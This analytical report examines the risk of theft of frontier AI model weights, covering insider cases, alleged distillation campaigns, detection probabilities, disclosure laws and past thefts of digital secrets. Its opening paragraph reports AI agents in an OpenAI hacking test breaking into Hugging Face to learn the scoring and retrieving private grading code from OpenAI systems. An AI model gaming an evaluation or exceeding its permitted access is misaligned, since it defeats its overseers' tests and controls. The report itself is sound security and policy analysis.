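In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code. That code is not a set of weights, and no human thief is known to have received it, but the agents got further into a leading developer's research systems than the hacker of 2023 apparently did.

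### Which attackers succeeded, and against what

RAND has not graded these incidents, so the grades below are estimates based on its definitions, which put insiders at OC3. The table leaves out the OpenAI agents because RAND's grades describe human attackers, and the recording case because too few facts about it are public.

| Incident | What the taker got | Likely attacker grade | Time until the company noticed | Time until the public knew |
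|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Designs of AI chips and data centers | OC3, as an insider | 19 months | 22 months |
| Li at xAI, as alleged | Source code | OC3, as an insider | 17 days | Five weeks |
| OpenAI's messaging systems | Employees' discussions of technology | OC1 or OC2, if OpenAI judged the hacker correctly | Not public | More than a year |
| Mistral | Control of some published packages, and perhaps code repositories | OC2 or OC3 | Hours | About a day |
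| Mythos Preview | Use of the model | Probably OC3 or lower | Not public | Within weeks |

None of these takers has been shown to have needed the resources of a state, and Ding did not need much skill either. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." Yet Google, which has one of the most experienced security teams in the industry, overlooked most of it for a year and a half. A company that wants to keep its designs and code from a determined employee therefore needs more than ordinary monitoring. The relevant standard is RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop insiders.

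The same people could not necessarily have taken the weights. Hundreds of employees may need design documents or source code for their daily work, but a company can let most of them use a model without letting them copy it. Ding also removed documents in small batches over a year, which would be much harder to do unnoticed with a file as large as a frontier model's weights.

These cases also do not prove that the defenses around weights work, because there is no public sign that any of the people who took material tried to copy a frontier model's weights and failed. Ding wanted to build supercomputers, for which chip and data center designs were more useful than a copy of Gemini. Li was on his way to a company that had strong models of its own and could not openly have sold access to Grok. A documented attempt to copy the weights that a company detected and stopped would be much better evidence,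 but none of these incidents provides one.

The cases weaken one possible explanation for the clean record, that nobody cares enough about AI companies' secrets to steal them. Ding risked decades in prison for documents that would have been only a starting point for his company. The cases also lend some support to the matter-of-time argument's premise that AI companies protect their secrets no better than other organizations do, at least for code and internal documents. That premise remains untested for weights, as does any AI company's ability to withstand an OC4 or OC5 operation.

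## Is copying a model through its own answers a form of theft?

American developers accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their closed models on a large scale since late 2024. US officials call this stealing. If they are right, the lack of any confirmed theft of model weights matters much less than it seems to.

### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong model, called the teacher, to train a weaker one, called the student. The student's developer writes a large set of questions or tasks, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers, and trains the student to give similar ones. As in any other training, this gradually adjusts the student's weights. Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security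 and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She told the senators that with language models, developers often use distillation to produce training data.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists three uses for a teacher model besides supplying answers to imitate. A developer can try to extract the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, which many companies hide. It can have the teacher remove errors from training data. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at a task, which helps most when success is hard to judge, as in translating a large program into another programming language without breaking any feature.

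The student mainly gains skill at the kinds of tasks its developer asked the teacher about. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it may not pick up abilities that the questions didn't cover. Its developer still needs a capable model to start from, and the chips and engineers to train it. Toner said that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale." Someone who steals the weights gets the teacher itself, including abilities nobody has thought to test yet.

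### What the developers and agencies allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, posted on February 23, 2026, is the most detailed account from a developer. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run networks of false accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network held more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

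Anthropic said that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic said that other companies had corroborated some of these details. But it summarized its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

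In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) puts it at 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. The NSA, the FBI and CISA issued their joint advisory against six companies on September 8. The table combines Anthropic's counts with the agencies' allegations, as summarized in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

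| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the agencies alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and other training data |
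| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| StepFun | No public count | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | No public count | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. The three that Anthropic named in February had not commented when TechInformed covered the accusation either, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. One reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, after a White House adviser accused the company in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Xian pointed out that Fable was released on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS," as quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s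 Kimi K3*.

The joke works well against the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, but less well against the agencies' allegation that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable. A developer can also add a teacher model's answers late in training. And people could use Fable before July 1, since Uren describes Anthropic as restoring customers' access after the US government lifted export controls on the model.

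The Chinese companies' gains from distillation are harder to establish than the volume of their queries. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese developers keep up, and that public information did not show how significant it was. The agencies may have secret evidence that she lacked. Measuring the gains directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

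CNAS relies instead on the volume of text. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune its R1 model. CNAS argues that the Claude data, even divided among the three companies, would exceed that set by orders of magnitude. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges. If those were of average length, it got between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 set. The argument is much stronger for MiniMax, which accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges.

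### The dispute over the word "theft"

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, described Moonshot's alleged distillation as "stealing proprietary US technology," and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called it a "heist." According to Shen, several AI experts replied that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. China's commerce ministry said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the ministry called distillation "essentially a neutral technical means," as quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

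The accusers agree that distillation is often legitimate. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers distill its models. Academic researchers do it too. Anthropic called the method "widely used and legitimate" in the post where it accused the three companies. It objects to companies that use false accounts to get around its rules and train rival products on its models' answers.

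American law has no settled name for copying a model through its own answers. Toner described it as a breach of the developers' terms of service, which is a contractual violation. She added that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, a court might treat that as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. CNAS thinks the false accounts may amount to wire fraud and unauthorized computer access, which are crimes whatever the account holder does with the answers. A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify and punish distillation by foreign adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in April. The bill's title calls distillation theft, but neither Toner nor CNAS cites a court decision that settles the question.

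The accusers also have interests at stake. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot, a competitor for customers, on September 30. Anthropic used its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. As CyberScoop points out, American AI companies also face lawsuits from artists, authors and news organizations over training on their work without permission. The accusations could still be true, but the lawsuits make it awkward for the companies to argue that learning from someone else's output without consent is theft in itself.

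Whether or not the law treats distillation as theft, it leaves the weights under the developer's control, which affects what defenses are useful as well as how cases are counted. A company can put hardware limits on how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights, but it has to let answers out because it sells them. CNAS likewise says that distillation circumvents the defenses companies have built around weights. The theft of millions of answers would therefore be a good reason to screen customers and look for suspicious patterns of use, but not to spend more on guarding the weights.

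### A sign of intent or a substitute?

Even if distillation isn't weight theft, it may change how likely weight theft is. People could conclude from the distillation campaigns that organized groups want frontier abilities badly enough to break rules for them, and so will go after weights too. They could also conclude that these groups have found an easier way to get those abilities and don't need to steal the weights.

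The alleged campaigns show determination. The companies kept them up for weeks or months and, if Anthropic is right, adapted within a day when a better model appeared. Cheung (2026) reports in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 describe how to distill leading models, mainly to capture their step-by-step reasoning. Anyone this determined to copy leading models would also have a motive to steal their weights.

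But evading a sales ban is a much smaller step than breaking into a company's servers, and it is common in China. Uren describes a gray market in which professors, students, programmers and hobbyists buy access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Some resellers log their customers' questions and Claude's answers and sell the logs to model developers, who can then distill Claude without opening any false accounts. The punishment has also been mild. The US government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Companies therefore have good reasons to distill a rival's models whether or not they would hack the rival, so distillation is only weak evidence that a company would do so.

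It is even less informative about intelligence services, which are better equipped than a commercial laboratory to defeat strong defenses. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness," which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed them.

The substitution argument is stronger for companies. A developer such as Alibaba or Moonshot wants to improve a model it can sell under its own name, and distilled data lets it do that at low cost and with little legal risk. A stolen copy of Claude would be hard to sell openly, because Anthropic might recognize it, as Mistral recognized miqu within days. Alibaba also has shares listed in New York and operates in the United States, so it has more to lose from a proven break-in than from a broken user agreement.

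For other possible thieves, distillation is a poor substitute for stealing the weights. A criminal group that wants a powerful model without safeguards usually can't train one. A government that wants to use a restricted model such as Mythos can't distill it without first getting access. Uren thinks the export controls on Mythos and Fable, which applied until the end of June, probably would have prevented distillation, but only because they kept practically everyone from using the models. Answers from released models may also not be enough for a country that wants to overtake the leading developers, not just follow them closely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put this more bluntly in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), saying of the Chinese that "they can never get ahead of us" by distilling. Stolen weights would also make distillation easier,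 because the thief could query the model without limit and the developer couldn't close the thief's account.

Distillation probably makes weight theft somewhat less attractive to Chinese AI companies as long as access to the models stays cheap, and changes little for spies and criminals. It is one of several possible reasons why nobody is known to have stolen frontier weights. That reason could disappear, because if a developer blocks distillation or keeps its best model for internal use, the weights become the main target.

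Investigators could test which inference is right by looking for links between distillation and attempted break-ins. If companies wanted weights all along, the same people or servers should be behind both. According to CyberScoop and The Next Web, the agencies' September advisory accused the six companies of misusing access to models, not of trying to copy weights. That is slight evidence against the intent argument, though agencies don't publish everything they know.

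If distillation is a substitute for stealing a model's weights, attempts to steal weights should rise when distillation becomes harder. Anthropic could roughly test this by comparing the number of attempted intrusions during the weeks of export controls on Fable and Mythos with the number before and after. But those weeks may have been too short a time for anyone to plan a serious operation.

The companies' own plans would be the most direct evidence. Toner urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to look for emails, messages and memos about distillation campaigns or other attempts to take American AI technology, and to find out whether the companies coordinate with one another or get help from the government. Evidence that a company rejected a break-in because distillation was good enough would support the substitution argument. If the company instead saw distillation as a stopgap until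 someone could obtain the weights, the campaigns would look much more like a warning of weight theft.

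## How much does the lack of a known case prove?

The no-precedent argument depends on its second premise, that if someone had stolen a frontier model's weights, the public would very probably know by now. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that the public would know about such a theft. Simple arithmetic shows how much the clean record proves at different values of *d*.

### How many thefts could the record hide?

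Suppose that thieves succeed at an average rate of *r* thefts per company-year, where a company-year is one leading developer in business for one year. Over *T* company-years, one would expect *r* × *T* thefts, of which the public would know about *r* × *d* × *T*. If the rate is steady and the thefts are independent of one another, the chance that the public knows of none is

exp(−*r* × *d* × *T*)

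where exp is the exponential function. With one known theft expected, the chance of hearing about none is 37 percent. With three expected, it is only 5 percent. A rate that should have produced more than three known thefts is therefore hard to reconcile with a clean record, which gives a 95 percent upper limit on the rate:

*r* = 3 / (*d* × *T*), approximately.

Five leading companies over three years give a *T* of 15. These figures are illustrative, since people disagree about which companies count as leading. If the public learns of every theft, the limit is 3/15, or 0.2 thefts per company-year, which is one a year across the five companies. If the public learns of only one theft in five, the limit rises to 1.0, and thieves could have taken about 15 models in three years without the public knowing of a single case. A rate of zero fits the record best. The limit marks the point above which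 rates become implausible and is not an estimate of the true rate.

Even if every theft were detected, the limit would be loose. Suppose the true rate is 0.05 thefts per company-year, or one theft every four years across the five companies. There would then be a 47 percent chance of no thefts in 15 company-years, but a 63 percent chance of at least one in the next four years. So the fourth step of the no-precedent argument, which infers a low risk over the next few years from past years without a theft, is weak even if the argument's second premise is true. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would require all five companies to go 60 years without a theft.

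The lack of a known case does count against the most alarming views. Anyone who believes that every leading company has a model stolen about once a year must also believe that at most about one theft in five becomes public.

### Has a theft already happened?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, answers a slightly different question. Suppose someone thought, before considering the clean record, that there was a 30 percent chance that a theft had already happened. If no theft has happened, there is nothing to know about. If one has, the chance that the public doesn't know is 1 − *d*. With *p* for the starting probability, or prior, the revised probability is

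*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If *d* is 0.2, this is 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26 percent, so the lack of a known case hardly changes the estimate. If *d* is 0.9, it is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4 percent.

| Detection probability | Upper limit on thefts per company-year (*T* = 15) | Chance of a past theft, starting from 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 18% |
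| 0.9 | 0.22 | 4% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0% |

The 30 percent is also illustrative, and when *d* is low, the answer depends mostly on the prior. If *d* is 0.2, a person who started at 10 percent ends at 8 percent and a person who started at 60 percent ends at 55 percent, so they disagree almost as much as before. If *d* is 0.9, they end at 1 and 13 percent.

The formula treats "a theft" as a single event, but several thefts are harder to hide than one. If *d* is 0.2, the chance that three independent thefts all stay secret is about 51 percent, compared with 80 percent for one theft.

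### Who would reveal it?

The detection probability depends heavily on who the thief is. Someone who wants the world to have the model will post it, as happened with LLaMA and miqu, and the public will know within days, so *d* is close to 1. The lack of a known case is therefore good evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model from a leading closed developer in order to publish it.

A criminal who wants money for a stolen model has to tell either a buyer or the victim about the theft. In the 2025 investigations covered by the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients, 14 percent of organizations first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. In ransomware cases, the share was 44 percent. But a company that pays an extortionist may be paying partly for secrecy, and a private buyer has no reason to talk. For criminals, *d*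 is probably somewhere in the middle.

A foreign intelligence service has the most to gain from keeping a theft quiet. If the developer knew about the theft, it could fix the security flaw that the service had used and might want to use again, and the developer's government could retaliate. The service can run the model on its own computers without offering it to anyone else.

A single average for *d* hides these differences. If *d* is 0.95 for people who publish, the limit on their thefts is about 0.21 per company-year. If it is 0.1 for spies, the limit on theirs is 2.0. The lack of a known case therefore nearly rules out frequent theft by people who publish, but it is very little evidence against frequent theft by spies.

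When the thief stays quiet, the public finds out only if the company or an outsider notices the theft and someone who knows about it then makes it public. If each step has a 45 percent chance, *d* is about 0.2. For *d* to reach 0.9, each step needs a chance of about 95 percent.

### Would the company notice?

In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders stayed undetected for a median of 14 days. The median was 122 days for espionage, and the same for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, explained in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that criminals want quick results, while spies and insiders try to keep their access for as long as possible. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy spying tool, lasted 393 days on average.

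These figures probably understate the problem, because Mandiant can't measure intrusions that nobody has discovered, however long they have lasted.

Finding the intruders also doesn't always reveal what they took. Organizations commonly keep their computer logs for 90 days, so after a 393-day intrusion the records of the first ten months may be gone. Some intruders also delete logs. A developer could therefore learn that spies had been in its network and never find out whether they had copied the weights. The public might then hear only about the break-in, even if the weights had been stolen. The SolarWinds intruders had about 14 months before anyone caught them. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo said that outsiders still don't fully know what those intruders copied, partly because governments classify such information and companies often play down the damage.

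The figures for ordinary espionage probably understate the chance of noticing the theft of a frontier model's weights, because the weights are so large. Nobody outside the companies knows by how much, since that depends on how well each company monitors its own systems.

Slow detection also makes the most recent part of the record less informative. If a theft typically takes a year to come to light, the last of the three years in the example provides almost no evidence. *T* then falls from 15 to 10, and the limit rises from 0.2 to 0.3 thefts per company-year, even if every theft eventually becomes public.

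RAND makes a stronger claim, that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery. But the source it cites is its own 2017 study of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. A flaw can go unnoticed for years without any one intrusion lasting that long. Mandiant's figures suggest that the espionage investigators find typically lasts months before discovery, and that the stealthiest kind often lasts more than a year. RAND could still be right about the most capable states, whose operations Mandiant may seldom see.

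### Would anyone tell the public?

RAND has better evidence from its national security experts, many of whom said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. RAND concludes that anyone who counts only detected operations will systematically underestimate how common and feasible the most advanced attacks are. If "the vast majority" means 80 to 95 percent, then *d* for such attacks is between 0.05 and 0.2. The true figure would be lower, because the experts could not count attacks they hadn't heard of.

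This evidence is testimony rather than measurement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, only six of whom were government national security staff specializing in information security, so "many" may mean a handful of people. They were also talking about state attacks in general, many of which presumably hit government agencies that can classify what happened to them. An AI company would find it harder to keep a theft secret, because it has customers, investors and employees who may change jobs. The testimony is a good reason to think that *d* is low for state operations, but it doesn't support a particular number.

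The law might be expected to make up for this by forcing companies to disclose a theft. In the United States, it mostly doesn't.

| Rule | Does a theft of weights count if nobody has been hurt? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Securities rule, adopted in 2023 | Yes, if the developer is a public company and considers the theft material | Investors and the public |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | State officials |
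| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | A state office |
| Federal rule for critical infrastructure, still under review | Unclear for AI developers | A federal agency |

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents," including unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights or their removal. But as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, such access or removal counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury." The law would not require a developer to report that a spy service had copied a model and quietly used it for research. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports are exempt from public records requests, and companies may black out what they call trade secrets even in the versions that legislators receive. California will publish its first summary in 2027, with the incidents anonymized and combined.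 Thefts of weights could have happened even if the summary lists none.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier text, which the National Law Review described, covered any theft of weights that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Under that text, a company that discovered a quiet theft might have had to report it before it did any damage. The final act limits which thefts are covered in the same way as California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

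The federal rule, which would implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, would require covered organizations to report serious incidents within 72 hours to CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) that the rule was still under review at the White House in November 2026. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Companies can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from disclosure. Such a report would make the government more likely to know about a theft, but it wouldn't make the public much more likely to know.

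Of the four, the securities rule raises *d* the most. In July 2023 the SEC (2023), which regulates American stock markets, began requiring public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that would matter to investors. A company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it can't delay that decision without good reason. The SEC used the theft of a company's "crown jewels" as an example when discussing how promptly companies should decide, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk*. A frontier developer's best weights would surely count as crown jewels.

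But the rule works only if the company has noticed the theft. It also did not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for most of the past three years, because they were private companies. Under an exception described in JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Cybersecurity Rules*, the Attorney General can delay disclosure that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The theft of a frontier model by a foreign government might well meet that test. In May 2025 the American Bankers Association and four other financial groups asked the SEC to drop the disclosure requirement, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025).

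### The skeptic's reply

A skeptic can accept all of this and still object to assuming thefts that nobody has seen. Bayes' rule supports the objection. The clean record leaves the chance of a past theft unchanged if *d* is zero, and lowers it if *d* is any higher. Someone who thinks a theft has probably happened already therefore needs grounds other than spies' skill at hiding, which only explains why the evidence is missing. The history of comparable secrets is one possible ground.

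The skeptic can add that a secret this big tends to get out. If an AI company discovered that its best model had been stolen, its security team, executives, board, lawyers and outside investigators would all know. The arithmetic that Nevo applies to employees who might steal also works for people who might talk. Suppose that 30 people know and that each has a 3 percent chance per year of telling a reporter. If they act independently, the chance that the story comes out within three years is about 94 percent. If each person's yearly chance is half a percent, it drops to about 36 percent. As in Nevo's example, the result depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

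Several cases support the skeptic. OpenAI decided not to tell the public about the hacker in its messaging system in 2023, and the story came out anyway. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI said within days that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In 34 percent of Mandiant's cases, the organization learned of the intrusion from someone outside it. Reporters also find out about attacks, and before the SEC adopted its breach-reporting rule, investors complained that they sometimes learned about significant cyberattacks from the news first (Ho, *SEC Adopts Sweeping Cybersecurity Rules, Requiring Timely Reporting of Significant Breaches*).

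However, a list of secrets that came out, like a list of famous breaches, omits the secrets that people kept. Even the OpenAI story did not appear until about 15 months after the staff heard. Somebody had also noticed the intrusion in each of these cases, so the skeptic's reply is strong only for thefts that a company discovers. If RAND's experts are right, government officials can also keep a large number of attacks quiet for a long time.

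The second premise of the no-precedent argument is therefore believable for thieves who publish what they steal and for many thefts that a company has discovered, but not for a careful state operation. No data establish the probability of detecting such an operation, but 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable. The low end reflects the testimony of RAND's experts, and the high end reflects the difficulty of moving such a large file unnoticed and of keeping a whole company quiet. Within that range, the lack of a known case lowers a prior of 30 percent to between 28 and 18 percent.

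### Past years and future ones

These calculations all assume that the rate of theft stays the same, but it may not, because the models, the attackers and the defenses are all changing quickly. In 2023 a thief could have taken GPT-4, which many free models have since overtaken. Today's frontier models are far more capable, and the motives for stealing them may have changed.

The attackers' tools have also improved. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, but by July 2026 AI agents had broken into Hugging Face without a human directing each step. Meanwhile, Anthropic delayed training a new model to improve its protection against weight theft, which should make such theft less likely to succeed. The lack of a known case does not show which of these changes will have more effect. If the rate rose fivefold, a past rate of at most 0.2 thefts per company-year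 could become a future rate of as much as 1.0.

Counting only the most recent year, when conditions were most like those to come, reduces *T* from 15 to 5. This triples the limit to 0.6 thefts per company-year with perfect detection and 3.0 with *d* at 0.2. Allowing for thefts that have not yet had time to become known would raise it further. The most recent year is therefore too short to prove much on its own, though the older years that lengthen the record are less relevant.

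## How often have other prized software and digital secrets been stolen?

The matter-of-time argument depends on the claim that thieves have eventually stolen practically everything as valuable as a frontier model's weights. Six famous digital thefts are a starting point for testing that claim.

### Six thefts

The attacker grades in the table are estimates, because RAND defined the grades without applying them to these six cases.

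| Owner and date | What the thief took | Likely attacker grade | Time until the owner noticed | How the public learned | What the thief did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 (Operation Aurora) | Source code, reportedly including its password system's | OC4 | Weeks or months | Google announced it a month after noticing | No known use |
| RSA, 2011 | Secret numbers behind its SecurID login tokens | OC4 | Days or weeks | RSA announced it within weeks | Attacked the defense contractor Lockheed Martin |
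| NSA, by 2016 | Hacking tools | OC3 if an insider, OC4 or OC5 if a foreign state | Unknown | The Shadow Brokers published the tools | Published them; others used them in WannaCry and NotPetya |
| SolarWinds and its customers, 2019 to 2020 | Emails, documents, certificates and some source code | OC4 or OC5 | About 14 months | A customer, the security firm FireEye, found the intrusion and announced it | Spied; most of the contents remain unknown |
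| Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, 2022 (Lapsus$) | Parts of their source code | OC2 or OC3 | Days or weeks | The thieves boasted and posted files | Tried extortion and published the files |
| F5, 2023 to 2025 | Parts of its source code and notes on unfixed flaws | OC4 | Reportedly about 20 months | F5 told investors | Unknown |

Even owners with security expertise had secrets stolen. RSA and F5 sold security products, and the NSA is one of the world's most capable hacking organizations. But in most of the cases the thief took only part of what the owner had, and the value of that part varied widely.

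### Source code takes work to exploit

In four of the six cases, the thief got source code, the instructions that programmers write. A thief can search it for weaknesses in the owner's products or study it to learn how the owner solved a technical problem, but both take time and skill.

In December 2009, Google noticed that intruders had stolen some of its intellectual property, and it traced them to China. The same campaign took trade secrets from other leading American companies, according to RAND. The New York Times later reported that the intruders had taken code for the system that controls passwords to Google's services. Nobody has publicly shown that they used that code against Google or its customers.

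The theft from F5 had a more worrying aftermath, though the connection is unproven. F5 makes equipment that directs and protects network traffic, and its customers include 85 percent of the Fortune 500. Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) reports, citing people F5 had briefed, that hackers got in late in 2023 through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed to the internet against the company's advice to customers. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year, possibly waiting for the company's logs to expire. People familiar with the matter blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, according to both that article and Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025). A Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

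F5 learned of the intrusion on August 9, 2025, and disclosed it on October 15, 67 days later. The Justice Department had authorized the delay, according to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*. The national security exception to the SEC's disclosure rule has therefore already been used to delay disclosure of a state's theft of source code. CyberScoop also reported that the intruders had copied details of flaws F5 was still fixing and configuration information for a small share of its customers.

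CISA warned that the stolen code could give the thief "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software," as quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). But two outside security firms found no critical flaws in the code and no sign that the intruders had altered it.

Since then, attackers have exploited at least two serious flaws in F5's products. F5 disclosed the first on the day it announced the breach, but described it as a flaw that could only disrupt its equipment. In March 2026, F5 learned that attackers could use it to run their own programs and were already doing so, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). The thieves may have read about this flaw before F5's customers did, since they had copied notes on undisclosed flaws. In September, attackers were exploiting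 another flaw before F5 had issued a fix, according to Constantin's *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (2026). Nobody has publicly tied either attack to the theft, and equipment this widely used attracts attackers anyway.

Stealing source code can take little skill and do little harm. Lapsus$, which RAND describes as a loosely organized group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other companies largely by deceiving people. Microsoft confirmed that the group had taken some of its source code, but said its security did not rely on keeping the code secret. The theft is not known to have seriously harmed Microsoft's products. An AI company could not be as relaxed about the theft of its weights, because their value to the company depends on nobody else having them.

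The SolarWinds intruders were far more selective than Lapsus$. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a person directed each of the more than 200 follow-up intrusions. Microsoft later found that the intruders had downloaded parts of the code for some of its cloud and email products. They also took hacking tools that FireEye used to test its clients' defenses, which were more immediately useful than the code. FireEye responded by publishing ways to detect the tools.

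### Why the NSA's tools are the closest match

Thieves can use stolen weights immediately, unlike most of the material in the table. The clearest exceptions in the table are RSA's secrets and the hacking tools taken from FireEye and the NSA, which were also useful immediately.

SecurID tokens are small devices that show a new login code every minute. Each token's codes depend on a secret number, and former RSA employees have said that the thieves got those numbers. Within about two months of RSA's announcement, attackers used the stolen information against Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped them. RSA was able to limit the loss by offering to replace customers' tokens. Replacing a token made its stolen number useless. The response cost RSA's parent company $66 million.

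The NSA could not cancel its hacking tools once they leaked. A unit of the agency that outside researchers call the Equation Group had built them to break into other people's computers. The Shadow Brokers, whose identity is still unknown, published them from the summer of 2016 through 2017, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

Other attackers soon used the published tools. De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* explains that one of them, EternalBlue, helped the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya, a destructive program that also used the leaked tools, followed in June. RAND cites an estimate that it cost its victims more than $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. North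 Korea, at least, may have had no part in the original theft and needed only to download the files.

Microsoft had already fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue in March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool, but many organizations had not installed the fix. Stolen weights would be harder to counter. Software makers can make a hacking tool useless by fixing the flaws it exploits, but no single repair would remove a stolen model's general abilities. People who obtain stolen tools or models can also improve them. De Tomas Colatin notes that someone reworked another of the NSA tools to attack newer versions of Cisco's software, much as hobbyists reworked the leaked models from NovelAI and Mistral.

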